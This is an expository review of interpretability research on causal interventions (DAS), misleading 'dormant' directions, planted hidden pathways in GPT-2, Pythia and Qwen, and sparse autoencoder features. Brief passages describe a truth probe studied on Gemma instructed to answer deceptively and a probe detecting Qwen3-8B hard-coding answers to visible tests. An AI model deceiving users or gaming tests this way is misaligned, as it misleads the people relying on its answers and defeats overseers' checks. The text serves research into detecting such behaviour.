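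A swap along a direction works only if the two inputs differ along it and changing it affects the output. A direction can get these two properties from different components. Suppose the inputs differ along a direction that no later part of the network uses, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected. Changing a second direction would affect the output, but its value is the same on every ordinary input, so they call it dormant. A direction halfway between the two has both properties. The inputs differ along it because of its disconnected component, and the swap affects the output because it also changes the dormant component.

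Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. The hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry is disconnected because the output does not depend on it, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries *x* to the output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third entry from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead leaves the third entry unchanged. The states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0), even though the second entry is always 0 without an intervention.

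### A dormant direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information to predict the other name.

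A feed-forward network, or MLP, sits between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task. It computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, which the model adds to the hidden state. At least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one inside the MLP and one in the hidden state after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log odds for the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the model gives the two names equal odds on average, and above 100% it gives the wrong name higher odds.

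| Place | Everything swapped | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Hidden state | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the learned direction had a large effect, but swapping everything made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the effect also disappeared without the disconnected part. In the hidden state, all three swaps had similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers removed the part that three of the later heads cannot read.)

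Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen often. If two components communicate through the hidden state, any MLP between them also receives the signal. The MLP's activations will probably differ between the inputs along one direction and be able to influence the later component along another. The researchers even found a misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. They recommend using DAS on the hidden state, which all the information at a given position has to pass through, and checking its results in other ways.

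The same problem affects model editing. In GPT2-XL, swaps along one direction in an MLP's activation could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues show that the one-direction swap is roughly equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights. This helps explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

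### Is the direction an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the developers of DAS, agrees that such directions will be common but objects to calling them illusions. It regards them as facts about the network's geometry, and argues that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it can also reject a good direction.

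In the copying network, raising the third entry by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal, is therefore disconnected from the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

That result depends on not rescaling the vector. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but restoring the vector to length 1 returns the output to 5. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish it from the faithful one in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Their claim about GPT-2 relies on treating the MLP as a separate component.

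Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A change in log odds can look large without affecting the answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its log odds fall by about half, but it remains the more likely name. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if swapping it halves the log odds, even if that swap alone can't change the answer.

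The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS could succeed by learning to produce that one answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts.

The disagreement is partly about whether two parts of an MLP that cancel each other out belong to the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation on this scale is unlikely to be common. Even if it were common, the successful swap would not show that the MLP affects which name the model normally chooses. Swapping the whole MLP tests this better, and it has zero or slightly negative effect.

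### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. Copying the whole hidden state involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself transmits from that place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split a state into parts at right angles to each other, and the changes are small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

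The copying network is linear, so the effects add exactly. Copying along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, copying along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and copying the third entry raises it by 4. If we treat the first two entries as one component, copying the whole component has no effect, even though copying along (1, 1, 0) alone has an effect of 4. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the MLP.

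Intervening on a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the entire state. On CausalGym, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the entire state. In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to switch Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgement of a film from "great" to "terrible". Just before the output, intervening on the learned direction moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole review did.

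Most of this excess comes from the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They also found places inside the network where swapping along the learned direction had an effect but copying the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because the swap changed how strongly later layers attended to that position.

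A larger effect from a direction than from the whole activation doesn't by itself mean that the direction is false, since the direction in GPT-2's hidden state also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). But like the control tasks in CausalGym, such an excess is a reason not to treat a larger effect as better evidence that the model uses the property.

### Leaving the natural distribution

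A dormant direction has an effect only when an intervention creates a hidden state that ordinary inputs don't produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies when interventions push hidden states outside the natural distribution, the range of states a model produces without intervention.

Swapping individual coordinates between natural hidden states can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose a model's hidden states for some class fill a disc of radius *r* centred at (0, 0), which includes the states (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*). This point lies outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2, or about 1.41*r*.

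Such swaps always produce natural states only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes, only a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or its equivalent in more dimensions, meets this condition. Our toy models meet it because all four combinations of *s* and *n* occur.

The proof shows only that some swaps leave the natural distribution. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random swaps end up outside it. But Grant and colleagues also measured real interventions in language models, and the altered states differed from natural ones for all three methods they tested: adding the difference between two averages, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

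Whether an unnatural hidden state matters depends partly on how later layers use it. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector *v* for which W*v* = 0, then W(*h* + *v*) = W*h*. The new state may be unlike any natural one, but the rest of the network receives the same information. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the intervention changes only its size.

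Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how the same intervention can be misleading for one input and not for another. It has four inputs, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and three units. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if any unit is above zero. Its natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Its natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is zero for all four states.

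To turn a B state into an A state, a researcher adds the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates unit 1, as some natural A states do. But (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only unit 3. The network outputs "A" both times, but for the second state it uses what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway.

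An intervention that seems to work as intended in one context can cause unexpected behaviour in another. In an extension of this network, the altered state still gives "A" when a context variable is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network switches to a third answer, "C". Without the intervention, it gives "C" only once the variable reaches 1.

The harm also depends on what the researcher claims. Whether the network uses unit 3 matters if the researcher claims to have found how the network normally recognises A, but not if the claim is only that adding a vector can make the network answer "A".

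### Keeping altered states close to natural ones

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS. After a swap, the altered state ĥ should encode a known combination of values, such as a plural subject with a singular nearby noun. They average natural states that have those values to get a target, *h*\*, and penalise ĥ for differing from it:

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term is the squared distance between the states, and the second lowers the penalty when they point in the same direction. The full training loss is L_DAS + εL, where ε sets the weight of the penalty.

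In an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, a version that applied the penalty only to the directions for the task's variables reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The directions it learned also worked better on classes left out of training.

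However, the penalty applies to harmful and harmless divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural examples of every combination of values that a swap might create. Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell which divergences are harmful.

### Planting pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism, so methods for detecting them are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 Small, two sizes of Pythia (1.4B and 6.9B) and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

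The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". Each pathway unit measured the model's internal state along some direction and became active only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set this threshold higher than the value for any prompt in the benchmark, so the pathways were inactive on all of these prompts and the model gave the same answers as before. An intervention could still move the state past the threshold, and the pathway would then push the model towards one of the answers.

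They built four kinds of pathway, with 24 units in each modified model:

- A silent pathway consists of new units.
- A hijacking pathway drives one of the model's existing neurons.
- A distributed pathway drives 64 existing neurons.
- An in-range pathway drives 128 neurons but never pushes any of them outside its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They counted a successful intervention as working through the wrong mechanism if the answer changed back when the pathways were off.

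### Distance from natural states is a poor detector

An obvious way to detect these cases is to measure how far the altered state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random success produced by the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural state and a related measure based on local patterns of variation both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Successes that used planted pathways on the gender task were closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen think this is because a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter the answer, whereas the model's normal mechanism often requires a larger one. A procedure from Grant and colleagues, which also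 tests how the departure from natural states affects the output, had scores that varied from 0.23 to 0.87.

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the intervention. They first record the normal range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention, force every neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears:

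HPC = max(0, margin − clamped margin) / typical margin

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. The margin is the model's preference for the answer it gave after the intervention, and the typical margin is its median on natural prompts. If the intervention works through the model's ordinary mechanism, keeping the neurons in range should make little difference.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for silent, hijacking and distributed pathways. These scores are encouraging, but they partly follow from the fact that these pathways work by pushing individual neurons out of range. For silent pathways, the test is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success.

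In-range pathways are a harder test. Liu and Chen also tried replacing each layer's activity with the closest match to the pattern of similar natural examples before restricting the ranges. The table shows the AUROC for in-range pathways with and without this step.

| Model | Gender: ranges only | Gender: with extra step | Agreement: ranges only | Agreement: with extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
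| GPT-2 Small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helped in the three larger models, but on Qwen's gender task it still did no better than guessing, and none of the detectors tested on that task was reliable.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the modified models. The table shows the percentage of DAS's successes in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin. Each range covers the results for the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways.

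| Model | Gender (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

The results show that DAS does not favor the model's own mechanism when an easier one is available. We can't estimate from them how often DAS uses the wrong mechanism in an ordinary model, because Liu and Chen designed the pathways to be easy to activate and to have a strong effect. DAS used in-range pathways much less often, in 6–25% of its successes on the gender task.

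A direction can be misleading even if DAS learned it before the pathways existed. When Liu and Chen applied directions from the unmodified Pythia models at strengths between 0.2 and 4, planted pathways dominated 39–63% of the successes on the gender task, again excluding the in-range kind. This is a reason to be careful with interventions that deliberately overshoot, such as AlterRep at its usual strength of 4.

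Liu and Chen tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers only in GPT-2, where it helped. On the gender task, the share of successes dominated by these pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

The penalty didn't solve the problem for restricted DAS. Liu and Chen prevented this version from using the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which the states vary most. The restriction is meant to exclude the model's own encoding, so that any success must come from somewhere else. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often on the gender task, but planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of its remaining successes.

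### What about unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also ran interventions on the original models and called a success suspect if its HPC was above 1, meaning that restricting the neurons removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard interventions, including DAS and whole-state swaps, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

Restricted DAS in Qwen gave a very different result. On the agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes (32%) were suspect when Liu and Chen excluded one main direction of variation, and 47 of 155 (30%) were suspect when they excluded four. On the gender task, the rates were 14% and 12%.

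The suspect rate of about 30% in Qwen comes from restricted DAS, which succeeded in only 6% of its attempts on agreement. Ordinary interventions in the same model produced no suspect successes, so the rate does not apply to Qwen's successful interventions in general. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks with one main direction excluded, and none of those successes was suspect, probably because the model's real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

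The suspect successes in Qwen might also be genuine. They all involved normally active neurons that went outside their usual range, not normally silent units. Restricting those neurons may also exaggerate their importance by affecting later layers. Liu and Chen therefore call these successes candidates for closer inspection.

The low rates for standard interventions are evidence against silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, but they don't rule out in-range ones. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes involving the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% of those involving in-range pathways. If a tenth of all successes in an ordinary model relied on in-range pathways, the test would therefore flag at most 0.26% of successes for that reason, well below 0.8%.

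The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss effects that pass through attention. This is a serious gap because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that attention was responsible for much of DAS's excess effect inside the network.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The DAS directions described so far are linear. With nonlinear maps, an intervention can give the expected answers even when every altered state is one the model naturally produces.

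Model A from earlier has hidden state (*s*, *n*) and margin 2*s*, so its verb depends only on *s*. Another algorithm also always gives the right verb. It first computes whether the two nouns match in number, *m* = *sn*, and then recovers the subject's number from *m* and *n*. Someone might propose this algorithm as an explanation of A, even though A doesn't use it.

We can also write the state as (*m*, *n*), swap *m*, and convert back using *s* = *mn*. For "The boy with the keys", *m* is −1 and *n* is +1. Copying *m* = +1 from "The boys with the keys" gives *s* = +1, and A produces "lock". The algorithm also gives "lock", because a subject that matches a plural noun must be plural. A and the algorithm agree for every possible pair of sentences, so the algorithm gets a perfect score. No swap along a single linear direction could achieve this. Every result is one of the four ordinary states,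 so checking for unnatural states would not reveal the problem.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If a researcher can use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any neural network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
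- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

If each hidden state comes from only one input, a flexible enough map can identify the input and assign the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the map can output a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer, because at least one such state exists. The map can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

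Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they note that the one about outputs may not hold exactly. In their experiments, they tested Pythia models with random weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The untrained models couldn't do the task at all, but the maps still reached 100% accuracy on test data for an algorithm that checks the order of the names.

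Real maps still have limits, so an algorithm can fail because of the map as well as the network. In a simpler task, where a small network had to compare two pairs of objects, no map got much above 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer. Follow-up experiments suggested that the information was present but the map was too small.

Linear maps can miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly, but a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can find a variable that the model doesn't use. The same problem arose with probes, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

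Restricting the search to linear maps may not lose much for language models. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pre-trained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found nonlinear encodings in small recurrent networks. But this is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because most researchers have searched with linear methods. A linear map also doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, since linear DAS found Liu and Chen's planted pathways.

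Some nonlinear interventions can still be meaningful despite the theorem. A nonlinear probe, unlike the theorem's maps, isn't trained to produce the algorithm's answer after a swap. For nonlinear versions of DAS, an untrained network is a useful control. If the same map scores as well on a copy of the model with random weights, its score is no evidence about what the trained model has learned to use.

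## How can one find features that nobody thought to test?

Every method described so far starts with a property that a researcher has named. If a model chose verbs partly by how formal a sentence sounded, a test of grammatical number would not reveal this. Davies and Khakzar contrast probing, where the researcher supplies the concepts, with methods that discover concepts in the hidden states.

A model's categories may also differ from ours. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found features in a small language model that respond to anything predicting a particular verb form. Grammar books have no name for that category, and a probe for the subject's number would match it only roughly.

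One way to look for unnamed features is to examine neurons one at a time and read the texts that activate each of them most. This resembles neuroscientists' idea of a "gnostic cell", a brain cell that fires only for one concept, such as one's grandmother. But Davies and Khakzar point out that a single artificial neuron often responds to several concepts, and that large models have millions of neurons. For example, one neuron that Marks and colleagues examined seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers.

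### Splitting a hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions instead of neurons. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a sum:

h = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Each *v* is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each *f* is the activation of that feature on the current input. Activations are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero. The vector *b* is constant, and ε is the part of *h* that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training uses hidden states from ordinary text, without labels, and minimises

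‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term keeps the error small. The second penalises activation, so the SAE learns to describe each state with few features. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to 1990s research on sparse coding.

The toy models' hidden state (*s*, *n*) shows how this could work. Let *b* be (−1, −1), v₁ be (1, 0) and v₂ be (0, 1). "The boy with the keys" has the state (−1, +1), which is *b* plus 2v₂. Someone who read the sentences that activate v₂ could work out that it encodes a plural nearby noun, even if they had never thought to test for it. Subtracting 2v₂ would ablate the feature and give (−1, −1). Model B's output would switch from "lock" to "locks", and model A's would not change.

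Training doesn't guarantee this result. For "The boys with the keys", both features have an activation of 2, so the penalty is 4λ. A third feature with the direction (1, 1)/√2 could produce the same state with a single activation of 2.83, which lowers the penalty to 2.83λ. The penalty therefore favours a feature for "both nouns are plural", although neither toy model treats that combination specially. An SAE finds a sparse description of the hidden states, which may not be the one the model uses. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a known problem, since SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

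### Ranking features by their effect

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and hidden states of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the vector it described had entries. Ablating every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

estimated effect on m = (∂m/∂f) × (new f − old f)

Here *m* is a measure of the output, such as the margin between two verbs. One backward pass gives the gradient, ∂m/∂f, for every feature. In model B, the gradient for the nearby noun's feature is 1.5. The estimated change in the margin from reducing the activation from 2 to 0 is therefore 1.5 × (0 − 2) = −3, which is exact because B is linear. In model A, this gradient is zero.

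Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong. Marks and colleagues found that this simple version was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They used a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the old and new activations.

They first tried the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Some features detected the subject's number, and others detected the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. The SAE was trained without labels for clause boundaries but still found features for them, which agrees with the evidence from AlterRep that BERT uses clause boundaries.

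The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail was smaller, and its 86 components accounted for only 21% of the performance. Removing the SAEs' error terms from the hidden states also severely disrupted the model, so it was using information that the features did not capture.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues then used SAEs to correct a classifier that relied on gender when it was meant to identify profession. They trained it on Pythia-70M's hidden states to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. To check which property the classifier had learned, they tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

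The SHIFT method ranks features by their effect on the classifier's accuracy, and a person then judges whether each one is relevant to the task. The ranking produced 67 features. For each, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less probable when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant, including one that responds to female-associated words in women's biographies, and ablated them. The features they kept include one that responds to "RN" and "nurse". As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the 55 features still ablated.

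The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier chose the profession that the training data paired with the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
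| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Keyword similarities only | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used labels that separate gender from profession. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to ablate. They could not run SHIFT itself on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

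Ablating these features changed the classifier's answers in the predicted way on new data, which is strong evidence that the classifier relied on them. The result is weaker evidence that SHIFT can find a problem nobody suspects. Marks and colleagues had introduced the gender confound themselves, so they knew what to look for, and gendered names and pronouns are easy to recognise. A person might not notice a subtler signal, or might mistake it for a relevant one.

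Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test and applied it to over 200 SAEs. They trained biased classifiers on pairs of professions and on pairs of product categories, ablated a fixed number of features, and measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with unbiased training − original accuracy)

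By this measure, the original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. But Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a probe trained to predict the unwanted property, such as gender. Their test therefore shows whether an SAE separates two known properties, but it doesn't show whether a person can discover an unknown one.

For most SAE designs, larger dictionaries scored worse, even though they reconstructed the hidden states more accurately. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the main exception in Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split one concept among many features.

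A related problem is feature absorption. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can activate fewer features by using a "pig" feature for pigs and a "mammal" feature only for other mammals. A feature for words beginning with S might likewise miss an arbitrary 5% of them because other features have absorbed those words. A researcher who ablated the S feature and saw no effect on one of the words it misses could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that word's first letter.

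### The features of a truth probe

SAEs can also show what an existing probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues analysed a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements by answering "True" or "False". They used an SAE to split the layer 20 hidden state at the last position of the prompt into 16,384 features.

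They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking was based on how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. The model ranking was based on how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to each feature, measured by the average size of the gradient. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common, which is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance but still leaves the two lists mostly different.

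Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features that ranked highly in both, using longer lists to get enough shared features. Ablating 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

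The next table compares sets of 16 features, with results averaged over five runs. The "learned selection" contains the features that contribute most to the probe's score, taking into account how active they are.

| Features ablated | Answers changed (%) | Change in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1 | 16.4 |
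| Top of the model ranking | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Surprisingly, the features at the top of the model ranking had little effect. This is probably because the ranking used the gradient alone, whereas Marks and colleagues multiply it by the change in activation. The output can be very sensitive to a feature that is almost never active, but ablating that feature rarely changes anything. Since the probe ranking also ignores activation, the small overlap between the two rankings doesn't show that the probe is a poor guide to what the model uses. The learned selection came from the same probe and had nearly as much effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of answers.

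The difference between shared and probe-only features was also smaller on held-out data. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

### Why most answers changed from "True" to "False"

In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features carry the probe's signal for truth, so ablating them removes support for answering "True".

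The counts make the effect look more one-sided than it was, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the ablation and "False" to only 90. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. This still suggests a push towards "False", but the 4% figure is based on just those 90 answers.

Ablating the features also did not make the model more honest; its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect the answer, but this doesn't show that they represent whether a statement is true, or that the model uses them to deceive. A feature that made the word "True" more likely, whatever the statement, would have much the same effect. One could test for this by having the model answer with "A" or "B" and varying which letter means true. A feature that encodes truth should then make different letters more likely in different prompts.

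Another of their experiments shows why researchers should first check that the SAE captures the signal they want to study. The experiment used a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B has hard-coded the answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the error term. Ablating the 50 most important features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the actual hidden states.

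### How do features get their names?

An SAE's features are identified only by number, and there are thousands of them, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one. Karvonen and colleagues give the model texts that activate the feature, with the activating words marked. A second model is then given the description and 14 new texts, 4 chosen because they activate the feature and 10 chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The description's score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the random texts activates the feature, always predicting "no" would score 71%.

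Other scoring methods use the same information. In "fuzzing", the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In "simulation", it predicts how active the feature is at each word.

All these methods test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does. The description "the nearby noun is plural" would get the same score in both toy models, although only model B uses that feature. To describe what a feature does, one also has to look at how ablating it changes the output, as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT. They found, for example, that their feature for female-associated words also made "husband" and "née" more likely. One could score such a description by how well it predicts the effects of ablation on new texts.

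Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that descriptions of SAE features can score highly even when the model's weights are random. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, then scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the gap was wider in smaller models. As a control, they replaced the representation of each input word with fresh noise every time it occurred, and scores fell nearly to chance.

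A random network can't choose the right verb, but it still turns different words into different hidden states. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "the", and a language model can describe that feature perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They conclude only that good description scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned something about a trained model.

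Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. Description scores were again only slightly higher for the trained model, but its SAEs did much better at isolating known concepts and at the automated version of SHIFT. So some tests can distinguish the two models' SAEs, although the researchers caution that they designed these tests to compare SAEs for the same model.

### Features for "reasoning"

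Researchers can also read too much into a feature. Several studies have labelled features as reasoning features because they are more active when a model works through a problem step by step, but such text also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these features respond to the reasoning or to the words.

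For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature. This made 45% to 90% of the features more active, depending on the combination, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features increased by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

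Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini wrote texts that activated it but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased worked solutions so that the reasoning stayed but the activation nearly disappeared. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature with a few counterexamples could still track reasoning in most texts.

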